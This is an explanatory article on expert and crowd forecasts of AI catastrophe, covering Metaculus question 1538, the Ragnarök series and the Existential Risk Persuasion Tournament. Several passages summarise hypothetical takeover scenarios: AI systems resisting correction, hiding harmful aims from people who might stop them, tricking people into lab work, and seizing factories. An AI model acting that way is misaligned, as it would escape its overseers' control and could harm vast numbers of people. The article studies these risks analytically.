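# Will AI still count as a global catastrophic risk in 2040? Expert and crowd forecasts

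## What is being forecast, and by whom

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Academics, professional forecasters and users of public forecasting websites have published such estimates since at least 2008, many of them for the period up to 2100. Users of one such website, Metaculus, where anyone can register and make forecasts, also estimate the probability that the site itself will still predict, in 2040, that AI poses a global catastrophic risk (Metaculus, 2018). Their combined estimate was 85% in a copy of the page from the winter of 2024–25.

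That 85% is a forecast about what people will believe, not the chance of a disaster. A person can give it while thinking that the disaster will very probably never happen.

### Event forecasts and persistence forecasts

An event forecast gives the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, while a persistence forecast gives the probability that people will still rate the risk as serious at some later date.

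Suppose a forecaster puts 5% on AI causing a global catastrophe between 2040 and 2100, and calls any probability of 1% or more serious. (Leave aside catastrophes before 2040.) What will her figure be when 2040 comes? She sees a 10% chance that the years in between go so well that it has dropped to 0.5%. She sees a 75% chance that it stands at 4%, and a 15% chance that bad news has pushed it up to 13%. Weight each figure by its chance and add:

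0.10 × 0.5% + 0.75 × 4% + 0.15 × 13% = 5%

The total matches her current estimate of 5%, as it must, because if she expected her later estimate to average 8%, she would already have grounds to say 8%. She also thinks it 90% likely (75% plus 15%) that her estimate will still be above 1% in 2040. This persistence forecast is consistent with her 5% forecast of the event itself.

The 90% depends on the cut-off for "serious". If the cut-off is 10%, the same beliefs give a persistence forecast of 15%. The two kinds of forecast can even move in opposite directions. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in the 2030s should give a low persistence forecast, because nobody would be left to make forecasts in 2040.

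### How many deaths

The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. Metaculus uses this threshold, as did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the XPT as a contest between specialists and generalists. Possibly no event in recorded history meets the threshold. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the XPT, says that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

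The five-year window also excludes slow decline. Vredenburgh, a philosopher, discusses Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" AI risks, which are abrupt events, and "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller harms. An accumulative collapse could kill a fifth of humanity over forty years without ever counting as a global catastrophe.

For near extinction, Metaculus also requires the population to fall by at least 95% within 25 years. That would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as lived in the late Middle Ages. The XPT defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a later user-submitted question on Metaculus, uses the same threshold. Metaculus's threshold for near extinction allows about 80,000 times as many survivors as the XPT's threshold for extinction, so the two sets of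 forecasts may differ without the forecasters disagreeing.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", whether through extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a more measurable definition: extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays under $1 trillion a year or the population stays under one million.

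If AI systems held permanent power over eight billion people who lived in reasonable comfort, that could well be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. It would be neither an existential nor a global catastrophe on the definitions Rosenberg and colleagues used, because nobody would have died.

### By what date

Nearly all of these forecasts are cumulative. A probability "by 2100" covers every year from now until then, so it cannot be smaller than the probability "by 2040". If the chance of a catastrophe in each year is h, given that none has happened yet, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

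Take a man who puts the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, from January 2027 onwards, and never changes it. He also thinks that one such catastrophe in four would go on to near extinction, and that one in ten would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. His answers, to the end of each year, are these:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
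| The population also falls by 95% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1.8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.7% |

A journalist could accurately quote his forecast as either 0.04% or 7.1%. If he also sees a 2% chance that AI takes permanent control by 2100 and leaves most people alive, his probability of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense rises by two percentage points, but no figure in the table changes.

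Real forecasters shift in the same way. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, both worried and unworried participants typically gave a higher probability to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years than to an existential catastrophe.

Assuming a constant yearly chance simplifies the calculation, but few people believe the chance is constant. Someone who expects AI to match humans at most intellectual work only around 2060 may think the risk before 2040 is close to zero and still estimate 7% by 2100. Two people with the same estimate for 2100 can therefore have very different estimates for the next fourteen years.

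Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a separate question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The overall probability of near extinction from AI is that forecast multiplied by the probability that an AI catastrophe occurs. Different users may have forecast the two probabilities, so the product may not match any one person's opinion.

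### What makes it an AI catastrophe

Most writers have one of two scenarios in mind. In the first, people lose control of AI systems, which then act against human wishes and resist correction. In the second, people keep control and use the systems to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen.

Many cases fall in between. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen scenarios by how capable the AI is and who or what causes the disaster. Their examples include an operator who sends a wrong command to a robotic army, company owners who accept a small chance of disaster for profit, and an AI that causes a catastrophe while remaining under the control of the malevolent organisation it serves.

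Forecasters do not all count the same causes. In a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the XPT, Hadshar compares the tournament's figures with earlier estimates and notes what each one covers. Ord's estimate is for "unaligned artificial intelligence" alone, and the Future Fund, a grant-making body, likewise gave a figure for loss of control. The XPT asked whether AI would "cause" the deaths, which could include misuse, and the teams' written arguments covered runaway systems, militaries using AI in nuclear planning, and pathogens released by accident or on purpose. Ord's figure therefore covers more outcomes than the XPT's but fewer causes, and it is impossible to tell from the definitions alone which should be larger.

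Tamay's Metaculus question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* refers to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A reader could take that to mean only accidents and loss of control, since a weapon that works as its owner intended has not failed. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in one of their surveys, on outcomes over the next thousand years, by explicitly including misuse alongside accidents and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend).

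### Who answers, and how they come to be asked

Anyone can answer a Metaculus question that interests them, and 145 people had answered the one about 2040. The site displays the aggregate of their forecasts as the community prediction. It has also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to users with good forecasting records.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the best performers in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments they ran in the early 2010s. Their record is on short-term questions. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, which Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

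Organisers invite domain experts for their subject knowledge, regardless of their forecasting record. The term "expert" can be used loosely, and the XPT's expert sample included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks that study existential risk. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's questions on AI catastrophe.

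Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people. Their organisers typically write to everyone who has recently published at the main machine-learning conferences, and a minority reply. The respondents know how AI systems work, but few of them study catastrophes professionally.

AI safety specialists are the hardest group to sample fairly, because people tend to enter the field when they already think the danger is large. Studies can also select participants for their views. For their 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues wanted eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, and they began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the work. For the other side, they picked eleven people who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. This is a sensible way to set up an argument between two camps, but neither camp's figure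 can be used as an estimate of what specialists in general believe.

Polling companies survey samples of the public and weight them by characteristics such as age, sex and region. A good sample can represent a whole country, unlike a self-selected crowd on a website. But a poll respondent may spend only half a minute on the question, while in the 2023 project the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

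### One number from many

Whoever publishes a group's forecast usually has to reduce it to one figure, and the choice of figure matters a great deal for catastrophe forecasts. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The median (the middle answer) is 2%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is 13.5%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 19.5% and the median stays at 2%.

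Answers about AI catastrophe are often skewed, with many near zero and a few very high, so the mean tends to exceed the median. Tamay's question asks whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. An October 2024 copy of the page showed a median of 35.0% and a mean of 40.2%.

Neither figure is simply the correct one. The median is the group's middle forecast, so an extreme answer from someone who is joking or has misread the question can barely move it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, on questions whose answers are now known, taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over the individual participants, but nobody can yet check this for questions about 2100.

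The argument for using the mean is that the median is unaffected by how high the highest forecasts are. A reader who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right should put the probability at 13.5%. To defend the median of 2%, she would need a reason to think the forecaster at 60% is less likely to be right than the others.

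## The Metaculus question about 2040

The 85% that Metaculus displayed for 2040 is also a median, but one that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. Metaculus also displayed a range of 65% to 90%. If that range marks the quartiles, as it does elsewhere on the site, roughly half of the 145 forecasters gave answers within it and about a quarter gave answers above 90%.

Metaculus opened the question, number 1538, on 5 November 2018. Users can forecast until 1 January 2040, and the site plans to resolve the question on 12 July that year. In about 2021, the community prediction was 76% after 100 forecasts and 74% after 108. One user can make several forecasts, so fewer people may have taken part. The prediction had reached 85% by the winter of 2024–25. That figure is now nearly two years old, and forecasts on the neighbouring AI questions have fallen since then.

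Whoever resolves the question in 2040 will need to know how high a forecast must be, such as 1% or 10%, before AI counts as posing a global catastrophic risk. The copy of the page from that winter shows the title, dates and forecast but not this threshold, so it remains an unknown, t.

The question's background text takes the usual definition of a global catastrophe from an earlier Metaculus question, part of the *Ragnarök Question Series*. It also cites users' forecasts on that earlier question as a sign that AI might pose such a risk.

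### How the series produces an AI figure

Tamay Besiroglu, who posts on Metaculus under his first name, published an overview of the series on 15 October 2018, three weeks before question 1538 opened. He wanted to find out which catastrophes were most likely and what would cause them. Users do not forecast an AI catastrophe directly. They forecast three separate things:

1. whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in any period of five years before 2100;
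2. whether AI would be the cause, if such a catastrophe happened (the AI share);
3. whether an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the population by 95% or more (the near-extinction share).

In about 2021 the three community predictions were 24%, 22% and 51%. Multiplying them gives the chance of each outcome by 2100:

24% × 22% = 5.3% for a global catastrophe caused by AI

5.3% × 51% = 2.7% for near extinction caused by AI

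All the causes in the series, including nuclear war and engineered pathogens, share the first question, and each has its own version of the second and third. This makes the causes easy to compare, and users don't have to estimate a very small probability directly. Most people would find it hard to choose between 2% and 3% for near extinction from AI, but they may have a view on whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause a disaster.

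Besiroglu (2019), in *Ragnarök series*, reported results a year after the launch. A later Metaculus table, calculated on 10 February 2021 from 1,820 predictions, used the same multiplication and then combined the causes into a total on the assumption that they are independent.

Humanity could suffer more than one global catastrophe before 2100, which complicates the multiplication. A reader made this point in a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a June 2022 forum post that summarised the series' results. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in 2050 and an AI system did the same in 2080, it would be unclear whether "the" global catastrophe was due to AI. A user who thinks two disasters quite likely has to guess how Metaculus would answer that before forecasting the AI share.

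The forum post's figures come from the Metaculus prediction, not the community prediction. Metaculus staff have explained that this aggregate weights users by their track records and "extremises", meaning it pushes the combined forecast further from 50% to correct for crowds' tendency to be too cautious. On this measure, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023, when the author updated the post. The chance of near extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Near extinction therefore made up 51% of the chance of catastrophe in 2022 and 55% in 2023, so nearly all of the rise in near extinction came from forecasters thinking an AI catastrophe more likely, and very little from their thinking it deadlier.

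The community prediction was higher still by about October 2024. A copy of Tamay's near-extinction question from that time gives a 30% chance of any global catastrophe by 2100, a 37% chance that such a catastrophe would be caused by AI, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to near extinction. Multiplying the first two gives 11.1% for an AI catastrophe, about twice the 2021 value. Multiplying all three gives 7.5% for near extinction, nearly three times the 2021 value.

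### The rise and fall of the AI forecasts

Both AI shares have dropped since then. The dates of several copies are uncertain, so the table lists the AI share by how many people had answered.

| Forecasters | AI share | Range displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 244 (a count of forecasts, about 2021) | 22% | |
| 368 (October 2024) | 35% | |
| 380 | 36.9% | 15–75% |
| 384 | 30% | 10–66.6% |
| 410 | 28% | 13–54% |
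| 468 (June 2026) | 25% | |

On Tamay's question, the AI share in June 2026 was almost back to its level of five years earlier. The upper end of the range moved most, while the lower end hardly changed. The top quarter of answers began at 75% with 380 forecasters, 66.6% with 384 and 54% with 410. So there were fewer people, or fewer recent forecasts, at very high probabilities.

The near-extinction share has been more erratic. It was 66% after 148 forecasts, 51% after 155, and 68% once 226 people had answered. It was 57% on Tamay's question, with 230 forecasters, and 45% on a later copy of that question, with 241. By June 2026, Metaculus listed it at 30%, with 329 forecasters.

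It is unclear why the forecasts fell. Metaculus lets users list the "key factors" behind a forecast on its page, but in June 2026 nobody had listed any for the AI share. There is also no evidence linking the falls to particular events in the AI industry.

Some of the movement may not reflect much change in opinion. When the near-extinction share was 45%, the displayed range ran from 13% to 86%, so about a quarter of the crowd put the chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to near extinction at 13% or less, and another quarter put it at 86% or more. When a crowd is this divided, a few forecasts can move the median a long way. Suppose five people answer 10%, one answers 60% and five answer 90%, which makes the median 60%. If two newcomers then answer 10%, the median drops to 10%, although none of the original eleven have changed their forecasts. Recency weighting can have a similar effect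 without newcomers, because the few users who update their forecasts gain influence relative to the many who do not.

If the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 is still 30%, and the chance that AI would be the cause is 25%, then the chance of an AI catastrophe is 7.5%, up from 5.3% in 2021. The chance of near extinction from AI is about 2.3%, down slightly from 2.7%. The crowd would then see AI as somewhat more likely to cause a global catastrophe than it did five years earlier, but much less likely to kill nearly everyone if it does.

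### The limit on a persistence forecast

Answering Question 1538 means forecasting these forecasts, and probability theory limits what a consistent person can answer. Her probability today must equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each piece of news she might learn by 2040, weighted by how likely she thinks that news is.

Let p be her probability today and q the probability she will hold in 2040. She does not know q yet, but it cannot be negative. Whenever q turns out to be at least t, it adds at least t to the average, and in all other cases it adds at least zero. Therefore

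p ≥ t × (chance that q is at least t)

and, dividing by t,

chance that q is at least t ≤ p / t

This is Markov's inequality. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% today cannot give more than a 60% chance that her figure will be 10% or higher in 2040. She can give an 85% chance only if the threshold t is at most 6% / 0.85, or about 7%.

Even 7% is a high value for t, because it requires her to see a 15% chance that her estimate falls to exactly zero and no chance that it ends up above 7%. Any chance of a larger rise lowers the limit on t. If she instead sees a 15% chance that her estimate falls to 1% and a 10% chance that it climbs to 20%, the remaining 75% of cases must average (6% − 0.15% − 2%) / 0.75, or about 5.1%. The 85% is then only possible if t is no higher than 5.1%.

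The limit in the other direction is much looser. If t is 1% and her forecast today is still 6%, she could believe there is a 5% chance that by 2040 she will be certain of a catastrophe, and a 95% chance that her estimate will be just under 1%. Her persistence forecast would then be only 5%. Any answer from about 5% to 100% would be consistent with her forecast today. If she answers 85%, we can infer that she expects her opinion to change gradually rather than suddenly, which indicates how fast she expects the evidence to arrive.

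The table shows the highest threshold that would fit the Metaculus numbers if one person with consistent beliefs had given all of them. The middle row pairs the 2023 figure with the persistence forecast from the winter of 2024–25 because no persistence forecast from 2023 was available.

| Aggregate | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Persistence forecast | Highest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction, about 2021 | 5.3% | 74% | 7.1% |
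| Metaculus prediction, September 2023 | 6.2% | 85% | 7.2% |
| Community prediction, about October 2024 | 11.1% | 85% | 13% |

The 85% would be unremarkable if the threshold were 5%, but on this reading the forecasts would be inconsistent if it were 20%. Under some other readings, there is no limit.

### Which forecast the limit covers

The background text of question 1538 points to the question on the AI share, so the AI share is a likely candidate for the number to be compared with t in 2040. The title instead suggests the chance of an AI catastrophe. The difference matters because the limit holds for the chance of an event but not for a share.

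For example, suppose a forecaster puts 5% on an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% on a global catastrophe from other causes. Ignoring the chance that both happen, AI's share of the total risk is 5 out of 20, or 25%. She thinks that by 2040 the other risks are equally likely to have fallen to 1%, through disarmament and better vaccines, or risen to 29%, while the AI risk stays at 5%. AI's share in 2040 would then be 5 out of 6, or 83%, in the first case and 5 out of 34, or 15%, in the second. The average is 49%, about double the share today. Her forecasts are still consistent, because across the two cases the AI risk averages 5% and the other risks average 15%, the same as today.

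If the threshold is 80%, she gives a 50% chance that her share will pass it, which is higher than the maximum of 31% given by p / t. A share can rise because the other dangers have shrunk, so the answer in 2040 could be "yes" even if people have become less worried about AI. If Metaculus uses the AI share, the formula is only a rough guide. It would give a highest threshold of 43% for a share of 36.9%, which is near the peak, and 29% for the June 2026 share of 25%.

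The rule ties a person's opinion today to her own later opinion, whereas Question 1538 is about what a crowd will think. Suppose a computer scientist gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and believes that Metaculus users overestimate the risk and won't change their minds. He can consistently say there is a 95% chance that they will still predict more than 5% in 2040. The limit applies to him only if he would adopt the crowd's 2040 forecast as his own on hearing it, perhaps because the crowd will have seen fourteen more years of evidence.

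Combining many people's forecasts causes no further problem if the same people answer both questions. If each person's persistence forecast is no higher than their own p / t, then the median persistence forecast is no higher than the median p divided by t. But only 145 people had forecast question 1538, while roughly 380 had forecast the AI share at about that time, so well over half of the second group had not answered the first question. An apparent inconsistency between the two medians could come entirely from the difference in who answered.

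Forecasting a forecast can still be useful, because a prediction of what people will estimate in five years can be scored in five years, while a prediction about 2100 can't be scored until 2100 or until the catastrophe happens. One could break a very long forecast into a chain of short ones by asking each crowd to predict the next crowd's average estimate. But each crowd would be predicting opinions, so the chain would not correct a mistake that each crowd expected the next to share.

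Question 1538 is a poor link for such a chain in any case, because its answer is only yes or no. If t is 5%, 2040 estimates of 6% and 60% would both count as yes, although the first would reassure many people and the second would mean that the crowd expects a disaster. A question about the size of the 2040 forecast would have kept that difference.

### What else could decide the answer

The people who forecast on Metaculus in 2040 may be very different from those who did in 2018. Metaculus names AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have long been concerned about AI. If the site later drew most of its users from finance or public health, its forecast could fall below t even if neither the danger nor anyone's opinion of it had changed. A change in users could also raise the forecast.

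Some of the forecasters in 2040 may be AI systems. Metaculus already runs tournaments for AI bots, and in June 2026 a group of 185 forecasters on the site gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. If they are right, a site that wants accurate predictions will have good reason to use AI forecasters. The "yes" or "no" in 2040 might then largely reflect AI systems' judgement of how dangerous AI is. Someone who forecast 85% in 2024 may well have assumed that humans would make that judgement.

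The answer to question 1538 may also depend on which aggregate counts as Metaculus's prediction. On the question about any global catastrophe by 2100, the Metaculus prediction was lower than the community prediction at the time of a comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. To see the Metaculus prediction on an open question, users had to reach a certain level on the site and spend "tachyons", its internal currency. Suppose that in 2040 the weighted aggregate gives 6% for an AI catastrophe, as it did in 2023, and the plain one gives 11%, as it did in 2024. With t at 8%, the two aggregates would lead to different answers.

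The rules for closing questions have changed once since 2018. Before April 2023, administrators marked any question they could not answer as "Ambiguous". They now use that label only when the facts are unclear, and use "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Metaculus also sometimes moves a question into a group and replaces its page. If it did so with the question on the AI share, an administrator in 2040 would have to decide whether the replacement was close enough to the original.

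Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so users who care about their scores can ignore any future in which nobody can resolve the question, most obviously one in which the site has closed. In about 2021, users put an 85% chance on Metaculus still existing in 2030. At the same yearly rate of risk, the site would have a little under an 80% chance of lasting from the start of 2025 until 2040. The 85% on question 1538 is higher than that, so it makes more sense as the chance of a "yes" if Metaculus is still running in 2040 and can rule on the question.

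An AI catastrophe before 2040 could also leave the question unanswered. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) had a median date of June 2036 in one copy, from 161 forecasters, with quartiles in July 2029 and January 2051. The median forecast implies that if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100, it will more likely than not happen before question 1538 closes.

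That lowers the highest possible threshold further. If half of the forecaster's 6% falls before 2040, only the later half is left in futures where the world reaches 2040 without a catastrophe. Her estimates in those futures have to average about 3%, so she should expect to be less worried by then. An 85% chance that her estimates reach t then requires t to be no more than about 3.5%, half the earlier figure.

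The question could still be answered after some early AI catastrophes. If one killed 10% of humanity, more than seven billion people would survive, perhaps with Metaculus still online, and they would presumably say that AI still posed a risk. A catastrophe from another cause could make the answer harder to find. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of the world's population in 2035, Metaculus would probably resolve the question on the AI share as "no" and stop taking forecasts on it. An administrator settling question 1538 in 2040 would then find no current forecast on that page, even if the survivors still considered AI dangerous.

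## The case for a low probability

Superforecasters generally think an AI catastrophe this century is unlikely. In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, their median forecast was 2.13% for AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for AI causing extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for a global catastrophe, and Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for the same outcome.

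Even at 2.13%, AI could count as a serious risk in 2040. Someone with that estimate can consistently assign up to a 43% chance (p / t, or 2.13 / 5) that her estimate will be 5% or more by then. If 1% is enough to count as serious, the formula sets no limit, because 2.13 / 1 is more than 100%.

### How the tournament worked

Before the XPT, many people cited the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, said these were one person's forecasts and he wanted to know whether specialists in each field would give similar ones (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

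The organisers recruited 169 people. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the figure of 80 must be too low.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their initial forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
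2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields involved. They discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers combined these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own again.

Everyone forecast the main catastrophes and a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. To encourage good arguments, the organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

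Rewarding accuracy was harder, because an ordinary tournament awards prizes once the answers are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) pointed out that feedback on existential risks comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored better the closer these predictions were to those groups' actual forecasts. Someone who put the risk at 20% but expected the superforecasters to say 2% could enter both numbers honestly.

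The method assumes that people who reason well about a question are also good at predicting what other careful people conclude. There is some evidence for this. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to the method and scored others against actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But that experiment used questions with answers the researchers could check, and nobody has shown that the method works for forecasts eighty years ahead.

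Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the two groups forecast

These were the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament, with the number of people who answered:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe: superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe: AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
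| Extinction: superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters' for a global catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The groups disagreed much less about how deadly a catastrophe would be. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, while experts thought 25% would. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but it suggests that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

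Superforecasters did not treat 2.13% as negligible. A 2.13% chance of at least 800 million deaths means at least 17 million expected deaths. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They ranked it second, behind nuclear war, only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers.

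Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 0.0005%. Ord's estimate for the same outcome is 10%, which is 20,000 times as high.

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups together. Between the first stage and the end, the median probability given to extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

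Even this may overstate the effect of the arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful after months of discussion. He also thought that news during the tournament might have reassured the experts. Most of the change came from the experts, who lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also became slightly less worried, after having the chance to hear the experts' case for worrying.

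### Were the better forecasters less worried?

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates themselves. The five AI experts who did this best had a median of 3% for a global catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. The 16 superforecasters who did it best gave 1.82% for a global catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction.

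If reciprocal scores indicate good judgement about the distant future, these lower estimates deserve more weight. But the scores may instead reflect how well superforecasters know one another's views. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well, and that superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

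People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who puts the risk at 3% and expects everyone else to give a similar forecast will come close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. One who puts it at 40% and makes the same assumption will be far off for both groups. The less worried expert would then score better at predicting other people's forecasts, even if the true risk were 40%.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These participants made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they run little risk of embarrassment. A forecast for 2100 will almost certainly never embarrass the person who made it, unlike one for 2024, which could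 soon prove wrong.

This is a reasonable criticism of very high estimates, but it applies to very low ones too. Nobody alive today is likely to hold a superforecaster accountable for a figure of 0.38% for 2100.

### Why they thought it unlikely

Each team summarized its members' arguments, including those for forecasts above and below its median, and Hadshar collected the arguments about AI. The case for a low estimate depends heavily on how many things have to happen before AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone must build sufficiently powerful AI, and people must put it in a position to do harm. The AI must then act against human interests, people must fail to stop it, and it must be able to kill on an enormous scale.

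Suppose a forecaster gives these steps probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30%, 30% and 60%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. None of them looks like a confident prediction of safety, but the chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.9%

which is close to the superforecasters' median.

The calculation is easy to get wrong because the steps are not independent. An AI system that has harmful aims and can hide them would be harder to stop than an ordinary faulty machine. If the forecaster therefore raises the chance that people fail to stop it from 30% to 60%, the total doubles to 3.8%. She must also add the other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which doesn't require the AI to have harmful aims. One team summarized the opposing argument as "ultimately all it takes is one careless actor".

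**Powerful AI may come late.** Several teams doubted that researchers could reach AGI by making existing models larger, and thought it would take at least one more breakthrough. They pointed out that AI enthusiasts' bold predictions had been wrong before. One team thought attacks on AI systems by states, criminals and protesters would slow progress. The attackers might, for instance, corrupt training data or sabotage data centers.

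But AGI's late arrival cannot explain most of the superforecasters' low estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, and defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without it, the same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI. The increase was more than fourfold, but 1% was still far below the AI experts' 6% on the same assumption.

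The figures also fit together poorly. To be consistent, a forecaster's overall chance of extinction must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives. If the overall chance is 0.225% and the chance given AGI is 1%, the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%. (This assumes the 1% means extinction from AI, since the survey question did not name a cause.) Yet the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI system", which the tournament defined by a list of abilities, was 2060. They may have thought that such a system would still be well short of replacing all human labour. If they considered it AGI, their median date would imply at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, and so an extinction risk of at least 0.5%, more than double the 0.225% they gave.

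**Society may absorb AI gradually.** The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do than on how much it would change the world. AI experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the experts put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 at about 25%, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. Karger interpreted this to mean that someone can expect impressive AI and still expect the world to adopt it slowly and under regulation. Slow adoption would leave time to notice and fix problems.

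The teams expected this because they thought people would see the danger of handing critical systems to AI and refuse to do it, governments would regulate AI, and AI safety research would keep growing, with help from AI systems. Other participants replied that AI would get control of critical systems because it was so much more efficient, and that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI. The optimists' argument is strongest if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. If AI improved very suddenly, for example by redesigning itself, institutions might get no warning.

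**Killing a tenth of humanity is hard.** An AI would need physical means to do it, and some participants thought the proposed means were vague. One team argued that creating a new pathogen would require extensive laboratory work, however intelligent its designer, and that the AI would have to trick people into helping. Another said that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries would try to stop a hostile AI while it was still acquiring factories and raw materials. AI could also help defenders by speeding up vaccine development or making nuclear first strikes less likely to succeed.

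Reducing humanity below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors would be harder still. One team estimated that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000, and another two million people live in the Sahara. An AI at war with humanity would have little reason to hunt them down. One team compared them to raccoons, which humans haven't bothered to exterminate because they aren't a threat.

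The argument that people in remote places would survive works against an AI that kills people because they are in its way, but not against one that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding, which would kill people even in the Sahara. This scenario is also a counterexample to the argument that risk is low because AI systems would have no ill intent. Remote survivors are a reason to give a low figure for extinction, but they don't explain why superforecasters gave only 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

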